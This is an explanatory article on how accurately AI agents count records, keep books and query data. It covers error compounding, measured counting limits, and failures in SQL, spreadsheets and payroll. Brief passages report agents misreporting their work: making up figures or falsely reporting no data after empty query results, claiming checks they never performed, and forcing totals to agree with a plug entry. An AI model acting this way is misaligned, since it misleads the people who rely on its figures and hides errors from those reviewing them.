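# How reliable AI agents are at counting, auditing and bookkeeping

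## What counting, bookkeeping and auditing demand of an agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works through a task in repeated steps until it has finished. Companies now give agents clerical work that depends on exact numbers, such as counting the records that match a description, adding up a month's entries, or checking whether the books agree with the bank. A summary or an email can be slightly inaccurate and still be useful, but a count of 1,283 is wrong if the true number is 1,284, and a reader can't tell that from the number alone.

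### Agents, tools and context windows

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It has no memory between calls and cannot open a file. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the instructions and files, calls the model in a loop and controls when the loop ends. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gives the common shorthand "agent = model + harness". The model acts by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as query a database or run code. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, a point that the AI company Anthropic makes in its guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

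Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 200,000 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. At four characters a token, 5,000 bank-statement lines of 80 characters come to about 100,000 tokens, so a small firm's monthly bank statement fits in either model's context window.

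The model may not use all of it accurately. According to the same guide, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect that Anthropic calls "context rot". When a long conversation nears the limit, Claude's apps replace it with a summary, which may drop details, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Someone drafting an essay may never notice a lost detail, but if that detail is a running total or the list of records already handled, the final figure will be wrong.

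### From one sale to an audit

Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $40 in cash. Under double-entry bookkeeping, the shop makes one journal entry with two lines. One line is a $40 debit to Cash, because the shop now has more money, and the other is a $40 credit to Sales Revenue, to show where the money came from. Debit and credit mean only the left and right columns. A debit raises an asset account such as Cash, and a credit raises a revenue account. Similarly, in an example from the textbook publisher OpenStax, a company that issues $20,000 of stock debits Cash and credits Common Stock. All the entries make up the ledger, from which accounting software computes each account's balance.

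Every entry has equal debits and credits, so total debits must equal total credits across the whole ledger. Checking this catches many errors. For example, the written description of a journal entry in Penn State's teaching example *3.1 Bank Reconciliation* has a $61,000 debit to cash but $61,800 in credits. Software that requires debits and credits to match would reject that entry.

But a ledger can balance and still be wrong. In the same example, a plumbing company writes a check for $2,000 and records it as $1,760. The wrong amount is on both sides of the entry, so the columns still agree. The bookkeeper can find the mistake by reconciling the books with the bank statement, which means comparing the two records and explaining each difference. The company's books show $32,760 and the bank shows $77,040. Most of the gap comes from timing. The bank has not yet recorded a night deposit of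 $34,300 or paid out two checks worth $19,620, while the books lack $60,000 that the bank has collected from card payments. Other differences are errors, including another customer's $320 check that the bank deducted from the company's account. After the bookkeeper adjusts both balances for every item, each is $92,040.

Accountants close the books at the end of each month by posting the period's last entries, reconciling the accounts and producing what Syracuse University's *Month End/Year End* describes as a final snapshot of the period's transactions. Each month starts from the previous month's balances, so an error missed at the close carries into later months. Indiana University's *Overview of account reconciliation* tells its finance staff to begin by matching the opening balance to the previous period's reconciliation, and warns that the error in a neglected account may date from several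 periods earlier.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires the auditor to be independent of the company and to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of assurance, that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. An agent's review of its own ledger may be useful, but it is not an audit in this sense because the agent is not independent.

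### Five steps in every tally

Any tally involves five steps. The agent reads the records, decides which ones to include, keeps a running total, writes the result down, and checks it against something independent. For example, a shop owner might ask the agent how many of June's 5,000 card transactions were refunds, when the correct answer is 100.

Reading fails if the agent opens only the first page of an export or skips lines in the middle of a long file. Deciding which records count is harder than it looks. For example, the agent may have to decide whether to include a partial refund, or a refund that the customer requested on June 30 and the bank processed on July 2. Two careful people who settle these questions differently can report different numbers even if they do everything else perfectly. Keeping the total requires the agent to carry it through thousands of records and change it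 only when a record qualifies.

Recording the result is a separate risk, because what an agent reports may not match the books. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent can report posting 100 refunds when the ledger holds 97.

The check needs a figure that does not come from the agent's own work, such as the number of refunds on the card processor's monthly statement. Accountants call this a control total. If the agent recounts its own list, it may catch an addition error, but it will not find a page missing from the list.

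How much can go wrong at each step depends on how the agent does the job. It can rely on reading alone, in which case the harness puts the file into the context window and the model produces the answer as text. It can also write a few lines of code that pick out the rows marked "refund" and count them. The computer then reads and adds exactly, and the main risk is that the filter does not match the owner's question. But a simple filter needs a column or keyword to test, and many records have only a note such as "customer unhappy, sent the money back". For those, the agent can judge the records one at a time, store a yes or no for each, and use code to add up the answers. The addition is then exact, but any misjudged record still affects the total.

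### What 99.9 percent accuracy buys

Tests of language models usually report an average, the share of items that the model got right. Suppose an agent handles each of the 5,000 transactions correctly with a probability of 99.9 percent. It will make five errors on average. The chance that it makes none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times:

0.999^5000 ≈ 0.0067

That is about two-thirds of 1 percent. An owner who needs every record right would get such a month about once in 150.

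The sum also runs backwards. If p is the accuracy on each record and s is the desired chance of a clean run, the longest job that meets the requirement has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

records. At 99.9 percent accuracy and even odds, H is about 693. To have even odds of a clean run over all 5,000 transactions, the agent would need about 99.986 percent accuracy, and for a 99 percent chance about 99.9998 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long language models can keep executing a task, sets out this relation and draws an encouraging lesson from it: once accuracy is high, small gains go a long way. Moving from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises the 693 records to about 6,900.

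All this assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. The same study found that models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long run, but also that they sometimes repair their mistakes. *LEAD* (2026), which used algorithmic tasks and puzzles, likewise describes accuracy dropping quickly over long sequences even when every step is simple. For an agent working through a file in one long pass, the two-thirds of 1 percent is probably too high. Errors can also cluster. An agent that misreads one supplier's date format is likely to misread it on every invoice. For the same average number of errors, clustering means more months with no errors, but many more errors in the months that have them.

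The risk of error compounds across whole jobs, just as it does across records. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row. Testers write Pass^k for success in all of k attempts and Pass@k for success in at least one. Pass^k is the relevant measure for books that have to close every month.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

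Errors in individual records can partly cancel in the total. Suppose an agent counting refunds makes five errors on average, each as likely to add a refund as to drop one. The total is then typically off by about the square root of five, or 2.2, and it is exactly right about 18 percent of the time, nearly always because the errors cancel. With 500 such errors, the total is typically off by only about 22, whereas 500 errors in the same direction put it off by 500. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, whose errors in the two directions cancel, so it reports the correct total of 1,000.

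Even when an agent is equally accurate on every kind of record, its errors often don't cancel out. Suppose an agent counts the refunds among 5,000 transactions, of which 100 are refunds, and classifies both refunds and other transactions with 99.9 percent accuracy. On average, it will miss 0.1 refunds and wrongly include about five of the 4,900 other transactions, for an expected count of about 105. An error rate of 0.1 percent per record therefore produces an overcount of nearly 5 percent, because the agent has far more chances to wrongly include a transaction than to miss a refund.

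*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that, for fixed error rates, labelling each item and counting the labels is unbiased at only one true share of positives. That share is one half when the false positive and false negative rates are equal. Statisticians can correct the count using the classifier's known error rates, though *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out that the standard correction assumes the same rates in every group. A corrected count may be good enough for a survey, but it is little help to a bookkeeper, who has to know which transactions are wrong.

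A labeller with higher average accuracy can produce a worse estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records and had artificial labellers mark which ones mentioned a side effect of a new drug. The true effect of the drug was set at 1.0. A labeller that erred at random on 15 percent of the records led to an estimate of 0.62. One that was 93.6 percent accurate, but whose mistakes were nearly all missed side effects among patients on the new drug, led to an estimate of 0.37. Another that was 93.8 percent accurate, but tended to miss side effects in the comparison group, led to an estimate of 1.43.

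Those are regression estimates, but the same labellers would also get a simple count wrong. The 93.6 percent labeller makes about 640 errors, all of them misses, so it would count about 640 too few side effects. The formula behind the simulation implies that roughly 4,000 records have a side effect. The 85 percent labeller would miss about 600 of these and wrongly add about 900 others, so its count would be only about 300 too high, even though it makes more than twice as many errors as the 93.6 percent labeller.

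### How much error each use allows

In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise researchers to decide before they start how much accuracy they need, based on how they will use the data. This advice also suits clerical work, because how much error is acceptable varies greatly with the use.

A bank reconciliation must leave no unexplained difference, not even one cent. The U.S. Treasury's *Types of Reconciliations to be Performed by Agencies* tells federal agencies that reconciliations "are not complete until all differences are identified and explained". Even a one-cent gap matters because it can be what remains of two large errors in opposite directions, and nobody can rule that out without finding the cause. For the same reason, an agent that posts a plug, an entry made only to force two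 totals to agree, has not reconciled the accounts.

Auditors look for material misstatements, meaning those that a reasonable person would probably consider important. Some companies and auditors treat anything under 5 percent as immaterial, but *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accepts that threshold only as a first step in assessing materiality. Small errors can be material in combination, and materially overstated revenue is still misleading when equally overstated expenses leave the profit unchanged. The bulletin adds that public companies must keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail" even where an error would be immaterial to investors. That standard does not require perfection, but it means that an agent posting entries cannot simply apply the auditor's tolerance for error.

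In an election, how much error is tolerable depends on the winning margin, which nobody knows until the votes are counted. An error of 200 votes in the gap between two candidates can put the wrong one in office if the race is decided by 150 votes, but not if it is decided by 10,000.

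## How a language model counts without tools, and where it fails

If the shop owner pastes June's refunds into a chat window and asks how many there are, a model without tools has to work out the number from the text alone. It has nothing that works like the counter in an ordinary program, which holds a whole number and adds one for each item.

### From the question to a number

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the token's internal state, and passes these states through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to the state at each position. After the last layer, the state at the final position determines which token the model is likely to write next. If the model answers a counting question straight away, that one state must contain the total.

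Researchers have partly traced how language models count. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, located an internal counter that updates with each repeated item and partly relies on separators such as commas. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, altered the internal states of six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. In three of them, the count seemed to build up across the items until middle layers extracted it and later layers turned it into digits. The same changes had no effect on the other three, so the mechanism may differ between models.

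A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so it can list the refunds one at a time and use the list to give the total. Researchers can run many recent models with reasoning on or off and compare the results.

Dai and Fan switched tools off, and the other researchers whose results follow also had models answer from text or images alone. These results indicate what to expect when an agent has a code tool but answers without using it. They do not measure how well an agent performs when it runs code.

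### Short lists

Recent models make few mistakes when counting short lists. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, showed models three solved examples and then asked for the length of a list of up to 20 letters or words. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better at larger sizes. The version with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was right 78 percent of the time, the 4-billion version 96 percent and the 9-billion version 100 percent.

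The same models were much worse at finding an item by its position. When Zhang and colleagues asked for an item such as the third from the end of a 20-item list, the 9-billion-parameter model was right only 16 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27 percent of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four letters. A model can therefore correctly count 20 entries in a ledger extract and still misidentify the second-to-last one.

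Older models miscounted even short lists, in different ways. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30 percent for OLMo 2-32B to 86 percent for Qwen 2.5-72B. Qwen 2.5-32B often gave a nearby even number when the count was odd. In one comparison, it was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5 percent of the lists of 11. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11, while 99 percent of Llama 3.1-70B's were too low.

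A correction that works for one model may do little for another, even when both make the same mistake. Gemma 2-27B, like Qwen, changed odd counts to even ones. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to fix this by reversing and halving the output of one component in a late layer. This corrected 20 to 25 percent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma. In Qwen, it also made 182 answers wrong while fixing 84.

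### The length at which exact counting stops

Dai and Fan tested 205 models on longer lists of identical items. They showed each model a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", asked how many times "a" occurred, and told it to return only one integer. They started with one item, added one at a time, and marked a reply right only if the count was exact.

A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The first mistake is a poor guide to this, because nearly every model makes an isolated slip and then gets some longer lists right. Dai and Fan instead considered every point at which the record of right and wrong answers could be cut in two. Suppose they tested n lengths and cut after the kth, with c₁ exact answers before the cut and c₂ after it. The shares of exact answers on the two sides are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of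 the record is

c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The capacity is the cut that maximizes this, provided that p₁ > 1/2 and p₂ < 1/2. For example, a model that counts correctly at every length up to 60 except 41, and incorrectly at every length from 61 to 80, has a capacity of 60.

The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, which is still far short of the shop's 5,000 transactions. These are some of the models that Dai and Fan measured in both modes:

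| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Among models with a single measurement, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a capacity of 352, Claude Fable 5 had 317 and Grok 4.6 had 226. Small differences between models mean little, because five further runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities from 290 to 394. The catalogue does not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

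Newer models are not reliably better at counting. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620, but Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 all stayed below 180. Across all developers, the median count rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. The size of the context window is therefore a poor predictor of how many items a model can count.

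Accuracy also falls suddenly. In Dai and Fan's pooled results from repeated runs of Claude Fable 5, accuracy fell from about 80 percent at 313 items to about 20 percent at 345. An owner who tested the model on 50, 100 and 200 items would see almost no errors and have no warning of this drop.

Past the limit, many wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by a round amount, such as 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually got the last digit right, but it was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit. It made the same mistake when it wrote the number in words, giving "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297.

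Accuracy also depends on what the model is counting and how the items are separated. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when Dai and Fan separated the letters with commas, but only to 19 when they used section signs (§). *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) reports a similar effect with lists of distinct items, such as cities, chemicals and phone numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 differed by 41 percentage points between its best and worst categories, compared with 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 for Kimi K2. A trial on customer names may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model counts invoice numbers. Three of the four models tested were better at putting a tag around each item than at counting the items, which suggests that the difficulty is mainly in adding them up.

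### What reasoning adds on identical items

Writing out the reasoning did not generally help models count identical items. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models ran out of their token allowance while reasoning, but quadrupling their allowance raised their median gain only from zero to one item.

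The models' written reasoning shows why they miscount. With help from an AI model, Dai and Fan classified 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible work. In 247, the model counted its own output instead of the original sequence. It copied the letters or wrote a numbered list, then reported where its own list stopped, often at a round number. One model listed up to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual string.

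Claims of careful checking were no guide to accuracy either. One model answered 36 for a list of 37 items and wrote, "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but showed no counting. Another stopped tallying at 93 and said it would settle on 198, which was correct.

### A count that does not reach the answer

A model can write the wrong number even when its internal states contain information about the right one. Researchers look for this information with a simple formula called a linear probe. They fit the probe to internal states for which they know the true count, then test it on new ones.

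In the six open-weight models Dai and Fan tested, a probe on the early layers gave the exact count 69 to 96 percent of the time for lists within the model's capacity. Accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer. For longer lists, no probe gave the exact count, and only a rough estimate of size remained. The early-layer reading still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer reading fell.

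Models can retain more exact information about the length of shorter lists. Ait Hou and colleagues tested models on lists of at most 15 items. When a model gave a wrong answer, a probe still recovered the true length 85 to 96 percent of the time, but the probe did not work on lengths outside the range used to fit it.

A probe may find a count in a model's internal state that the model does not use for its answer. When Dai and Fan changed the part of the final state that the probe reads, the answer stayed the same. Replacing the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a different list had more effect. In 10 of 13 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the count then continued exactly from the other list's total. The same change worked less often in two other models.

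Several researchers have looked for where the count gets lost. Venkatesh, in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), found a readable count in all five small models he tested, but it reached the output in only two. In the other three, a component in a late layer overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. Garcia, in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), attributes the failure to a mismatch between how the model represents the count and how it selects digits. Adjusting only the part that selects digits improved accuracy when Garcia restricted the model to a single digit, but the model still got every answer wrong when it wrote freely. A small change to the attention layers raised accuracy in free writing to 83 percent.

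Large counts are also harder for a model to tell apart. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the internal states for neighboring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighboring small ones. A slight disturbance could therefore turn one large count into the next, even if it would not turn 3 into 4.

### Records scattered through a long text

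Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, tested counting on a task closer to business records than a string of identical letters. They hid between 1 and 20 short records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86," in essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked how many such records the text contained. They compared direct answers with written reasoning in 12 open-weight models or pairs of related models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

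Models that answered directly, without reasoning first, were reliable only for very small counts. In texts of 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy was 100 percent with 3 records, 30 percent with 10 and zero with 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 28 to 63 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 36 to 99 percent.

Shan and colleagues traced the difference to how the models find the records. When a model answers directly, parts of its attention mechanism spread over all the records at once, which the researchers call broad retrieval. The resulting state is a noisy mixture. A simple way to model it is to suppose that the model's internal estimate varies around the true count N with a standard deviation of sN, so that the noise grows with the count. The answer is right if the estimate rounds to N, which has probability

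2Φ(1/(2sN)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 5 percent, the model is right 99.9 percent of the time with 3 records, 68 percent with 10 and 38 percent with 20. The real decline was often steeper than the formula predicts.

With reasoning on, the model uses targeted retrieval, writing the records down one by one. Just before each entry, its attention concentrates on the next record in the text. In one example from Qwen3-8B, the next record received about 90 percent of the model's attention to the records. The final answer depends on the written list. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 97 percent when Shan and colleagues erased its internal information about the original records but kept the list, and fell to 1 percent when they erased the information about the list instead. A record the model leaves off the list is therefore likely to be missing from the total.

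The chance of a complete list follows the same rule as the shop's chance of an error-free month. If the model misses each record independently with probability g, it finds all N records with probability

(1 − g)^N ≈ 1 − Ng

where the approximation on the right holds only when Ng is small. The miss rate rises with the length of the text. With reasoning on, the small model Gemma-4-E4B found all five records in every 1,000-token text, but gave the right count in only 43 percent of the 20,000-token texts. That corresponds to a miss rate of about 15 percent per record.

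The formula is a rough guide. Shan and colleagues inferred g from the final answers without observing individual misses. Up to 20,000 tokens, the formula fitted the median results well, but accuracy predictions based on those results for 25,000 to 100,000 tokens were typically off by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. Reasoning can also lower accuracy at such lengths. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 when answering directly but only 14 out of 30 with reasoning, mostly because it used up its token allowance before answering.

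### Why reasoning helps with some records and not others

Reasoning helped every model count city records, but it made no difference to the median model on identical letters. Dai and Fan attribute this to the fact that a distinct record can be named and found again. After writing "Seoul, 86", a model can return to that sentence in the original and look for the next record, but after writing "a" for the 73rd time, it cannot tell which "a" it has reached. The two models that Dai and Fan tested failed even to copy such a string after a few hundred items.

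Comparing the two studies is not enough to establish this, because they used mostly different models and the city texts never held more than 20 records. Stronger evidence comes from tasks that Dai and Fan gave to the same models. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count of identical letters at 89, but it could start from a given number and apply at least 320 written increases and decreases without losing the total. That task closely resembles keeping an account balance. Models can still fail when they are able to name each step. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which could count to about 350, lost the running total at 276 changes.

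A model can list every item correctly and still state the wrong total. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list and count the shapes in 50 crowded images. For one image, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly but gave counts that added up to 188. It produced perfect lists for 20 images but gave wrong counts for 19 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced perfect lists for 39 images and gave wrong counts for all 39. Reasoning mainly helps a model find the items. Using code to count the finished list avoids the wrong totals.

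Most invoices resemble the city records, because each has a number, a supplier and an amount that a model can write down and find again. But an export that shows only "Subscription, $9.99" on 400 lines is much more like the string of letters. Log lines also vary. A timestamp or request number can distinguish one event from the next, but a program that writes the same warning many times a second may produce identical lines.

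Ballots are the hardest of the three to count, because a secret ballot must not identify the voter and thousands of ballots may carry the same marks. If election staff number the scanned images, a model can refer to "image 412" and return to it. Without those numbers, counting a pile of votes for one candidate is almost the same task as counting the items in "a, a, a" for a model that only reads.

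## Counting and calculating with code

When an agent writes a short program, a database query or a spreadsheet formula, the computer does the counting and adding. A program that adds one for every matching row works as well on five million rows as on 50, so the counting limits that Dai and Fan measured no longer apply. Most of the remaining errors arise when the model turns the question into instructions.

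### One total from 20,000 invoices

Suppose that on June 30, 2026 a wholesaler asks its agent for the total of all unpaid invoices more than 30 days old. The invoice file has 20,000 rows. At 80 characters a row it comes to about 400,000 tokens, but the model only needs to see the column names and a few sample rows. It then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
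FROM invoices
WHERE status = 'Unpaid'
  AND invoice_date < '2026-05-31';
```

The database tests every row against the two conditions and adds up the amounts from the rows that pass. This step is exact, and it treats row 11,000 the same way as row 1. Whether the total is correct also depends on choices the model made before the query ran.

First, the agent has to open the right file and load it correctly. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives an example in which files have no column names, so a standard loading command treats the first row of data as the names. Combining three such files then produces a table 260 times too large, without any error message.

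Code can also get dates and amounts wrong. An invoice dated 05/06/2026 is from May 6 in the United States but June 5 in Britain, and it is more than 30 days old only if the date means May 6. Amounts may be stored as text. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on deliberately messy databases in which one contract amount might read "$1,500,000", another "1.5M" and another "one million five hundred thousand dollars". If the code replaces any text it cannot convert to a number with a blank, the sum leaves out those invoices without warning.

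The filter involves business decisions. The query above skips an invoice marked "Part-paid", even if most of the money is still owed. It also measures age from the invoice date. With 30 days to pay, an invoice dated May 20 is 41 days old on June 30 but 11 days overdue, and the wholesaler may have meant either measure.

Blanks and duplicates can change the total too. If the model writes the first condition as "status is not Paid", SQL drops every row with a blank status, because it treats a comparison with a blank as neither true nor false. Duplicates often appear when a query combines two tables. For example, if a customer has made two part-payments on a $1,000 invoice, a query that matches invoices to payments lists that invoice twice and adds $2,000 to the total.

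Finally, the agent has to report the figure that the code returned. Agents often handle an empty or incomplete result badly. For example, a query for "Unpaid" finds no rows if the file uses "Open" instead. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs in which an agent's request to an online data service returned zero rows. In 41 percent of them, the agent wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, usually without hedging, and in 12 percent it made up a figure. Eleven agents tried other search terms, but none found the data. An agent working on a file can avoid this guessing by listing every label in the status column before it filters.

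Incomplete data, such as an export that stops at row 10,000 but looks like a normal file, is more dangerous than a refusal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents tend to accept partial or garbled output the first time they see it and base an answer on it, but usually admit failure when they get a "permission denied" message.

### The code has to read the original file

A program can read the rows from an invoice file, or the model can type them into the program. If the model types them, it may make copying errors.

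Dai and Fan tested this step separately. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a sequence of identical letters and had each model copy it into a tool call, with no counting involved. Gemini's copies were reliable up to 420 letters and Claude's up to 448. Beyond those lengths, Gemini left out whole blocks, making its copies 50 to 200 letters too short. Claude repeated material, making its copies up to 475 letters too long. The tool could not detect these errors, so a program that counted the copied letters would have returned the exact length of the faulty copy.

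Invoice rows differ from one another, so a model could probably copy more of them correctly than it could identical letters, though the experiment did not test this. Dai and Fan recommend passing the tool a reference to the stored data, such as a file name, instead of the data itself, which avoids the risk of copying errors. The same applies between steps. If one script picks out the overdue invoices and another totals them by customer, the first should save its list to a file for the second to open.

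### Payroll with and without formulas

Payroll calculations give some idea of when written instructions are enough. *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems* (Maclean, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI products on the pay records of 100 invented employees at each of five levels of difficulty. The easiest level required only multiplying an hourly rate by hours worked. The hardest involved overtime rates that depended on bonuses and piecework, taxes split between two states, and currency conversion.

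The researchers also wrote four prompts with different amounts of detail. The shortest only asked for each employee's net pay, and the longest spelled out the formulas. An answer counted as exact if it was within one cent on the three easier difficulty levels, or five cents on the two harder ones. The results leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often returned badly formatted tables.

On the three easier levels, the one-sentence request was enough. Every product got all 100 employees right, apart from a single error by Claude Sonnet 4. The harder levels, which the study calls "complex" and "very complex", separated them. This table shows the percentage of employees whose pay was exact:

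| Product | Complex, short request | Complex, with formulas | Very complex, short request | Very complex, with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 Auto | 85 | 100 | 0 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Pro | 85 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok Auto | 12 | 99 | 0 | 17 |

More detailed prompts did not always help. On the complex payroll, GPT 5's score fell from 85 to 66 percent when the prompt described the columns or the steps in words, and reached 100 percent only when the prompt included formulas. On the very complex payroll, Grok's average error was $28.93 with each of the three longer prompts, which suggests it made the same mistake each time.

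Maclean and colleagues conclude that complex payrolls need explicit, reproducible computation. Their results tables compare prompts and show where prompting fails. They don't measure how much code would help, because they don't compare runs with and without it. Code still makes sense here because the longest prompt already contained the formulas, and a program can apply them exactly to every employee. Having a model work through them without code only adds risk. The products tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

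### Spreadsheets with the right number and the wrong formula

Spreadsheet formulas are a form of code that accountants can already read. In *MBABench* (2026), Yen, Poeltl and colleagues tested more than 18 agents on building whole workbooks, using tasks from financial modeling competitions and a training course for financial analysts. An AI grader scored the workbooks out of 100 for accuracy, formula quality and formatting, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 92 percent of 408 items.

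On easy tasks, the best agent was Claude Code running Claude Fable 5, which scored 92.4. On medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate could not do without help, the best was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 72.6. The score includes formatting, so this does not mean that 27 percent of the numbers were wrong. The same models scored much lower in a harness that the researchers had built themselves.

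Several agents calculated values elsewhere and typed them into the cells. These values were usually correct, but a cell that holds 4,957.2 instead of the formula "orders times price" does not update when the price changes, and a reviewer cannot see where the number came from. Claude's web version filled the output columns this way in a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows.

A correct number can also come from a wrong formula. One agent had to add up a company's results over the previous four quarters, but the range in its formula was off by one quarter. The quarters were so similar that the answer still matched the expected one. Checking only the answer would have missed the error, which could produce a wrong total once the figures changed.

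In the researchers' own harness, none of more than 1,850 attempts left a visible formula error such as "#REF!" in the workbook. But on one of the easiest tasks, about money that customers owed, all four working agents made the same mistake, so comparing their answers would not have caught it. They recorded an increase in the amount owed but not the later decrease, and reported cash of $1,275 instead of $1,375.

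### Database queries that run but return the wrong answer

When a query has a spelling mistake or names a column that does not exist, the database rejects it and the agent can try again. But if the query runs and answers a slightly different question, the agent gets no error. In *ESQ-Bench*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 550 questions about six databases modeled on those of real organizations, had models write one query for each, and compared the results with those of a correct query.

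*SQL-RewriteBench* (2026) sets an easier task. The model receives 180 existing queries and has to rewrite them without changing their results. In both tests, some of the queries that ran were wrong:

| Test | Model | Queries that ran | Wrong among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 476 of 550 | 25% |
| Mishra and colleagues | GPT-4o | 489 of 550 | 37% |
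| *SQL-RewriteBench* | DeepSeek-V4 | 171 of 180 | 26% |
| *SQL-RewriteBench* | Kimi K2.5 | 108 of 180 | 10% |
| *SQL-RewriteBench* | GPT-5.5 | 178 of 180 | 4% |

Of DeepSeek's 44 wrong rewrites, 37 returned the right number of rows with the wrong contents, so counting the rows would have missed most of the mistakes.

Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the database, and also on the type of question. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's queries that ran, 13 percent were wrong on databases of 10 tables and 31 percent on databases of about 170. GPT-4o correctly answered all 15 questions about simple totals on the small databases. On the largest ones, it correctly answered 24 percent of the questions that combined several tables and none of the questions with an ambiguous term. It is therefore much safer to ask for a total from one well-kept invoice file than for one that draws on invoices, payments and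 credit notes in separate tables.

Reducing error messages can increase the number of wrong answers that come without a warning. When Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4o information about the tables, the number of queries that ran rose from 314 to 489, and the number of correct answers rose from 239 to 307. But the number of queries that ran and returned wrong answers also rose, from 75 to 182. With the extra information, the model used real column names, so its queries passed the database's checks, including on questions it had misunderstood.

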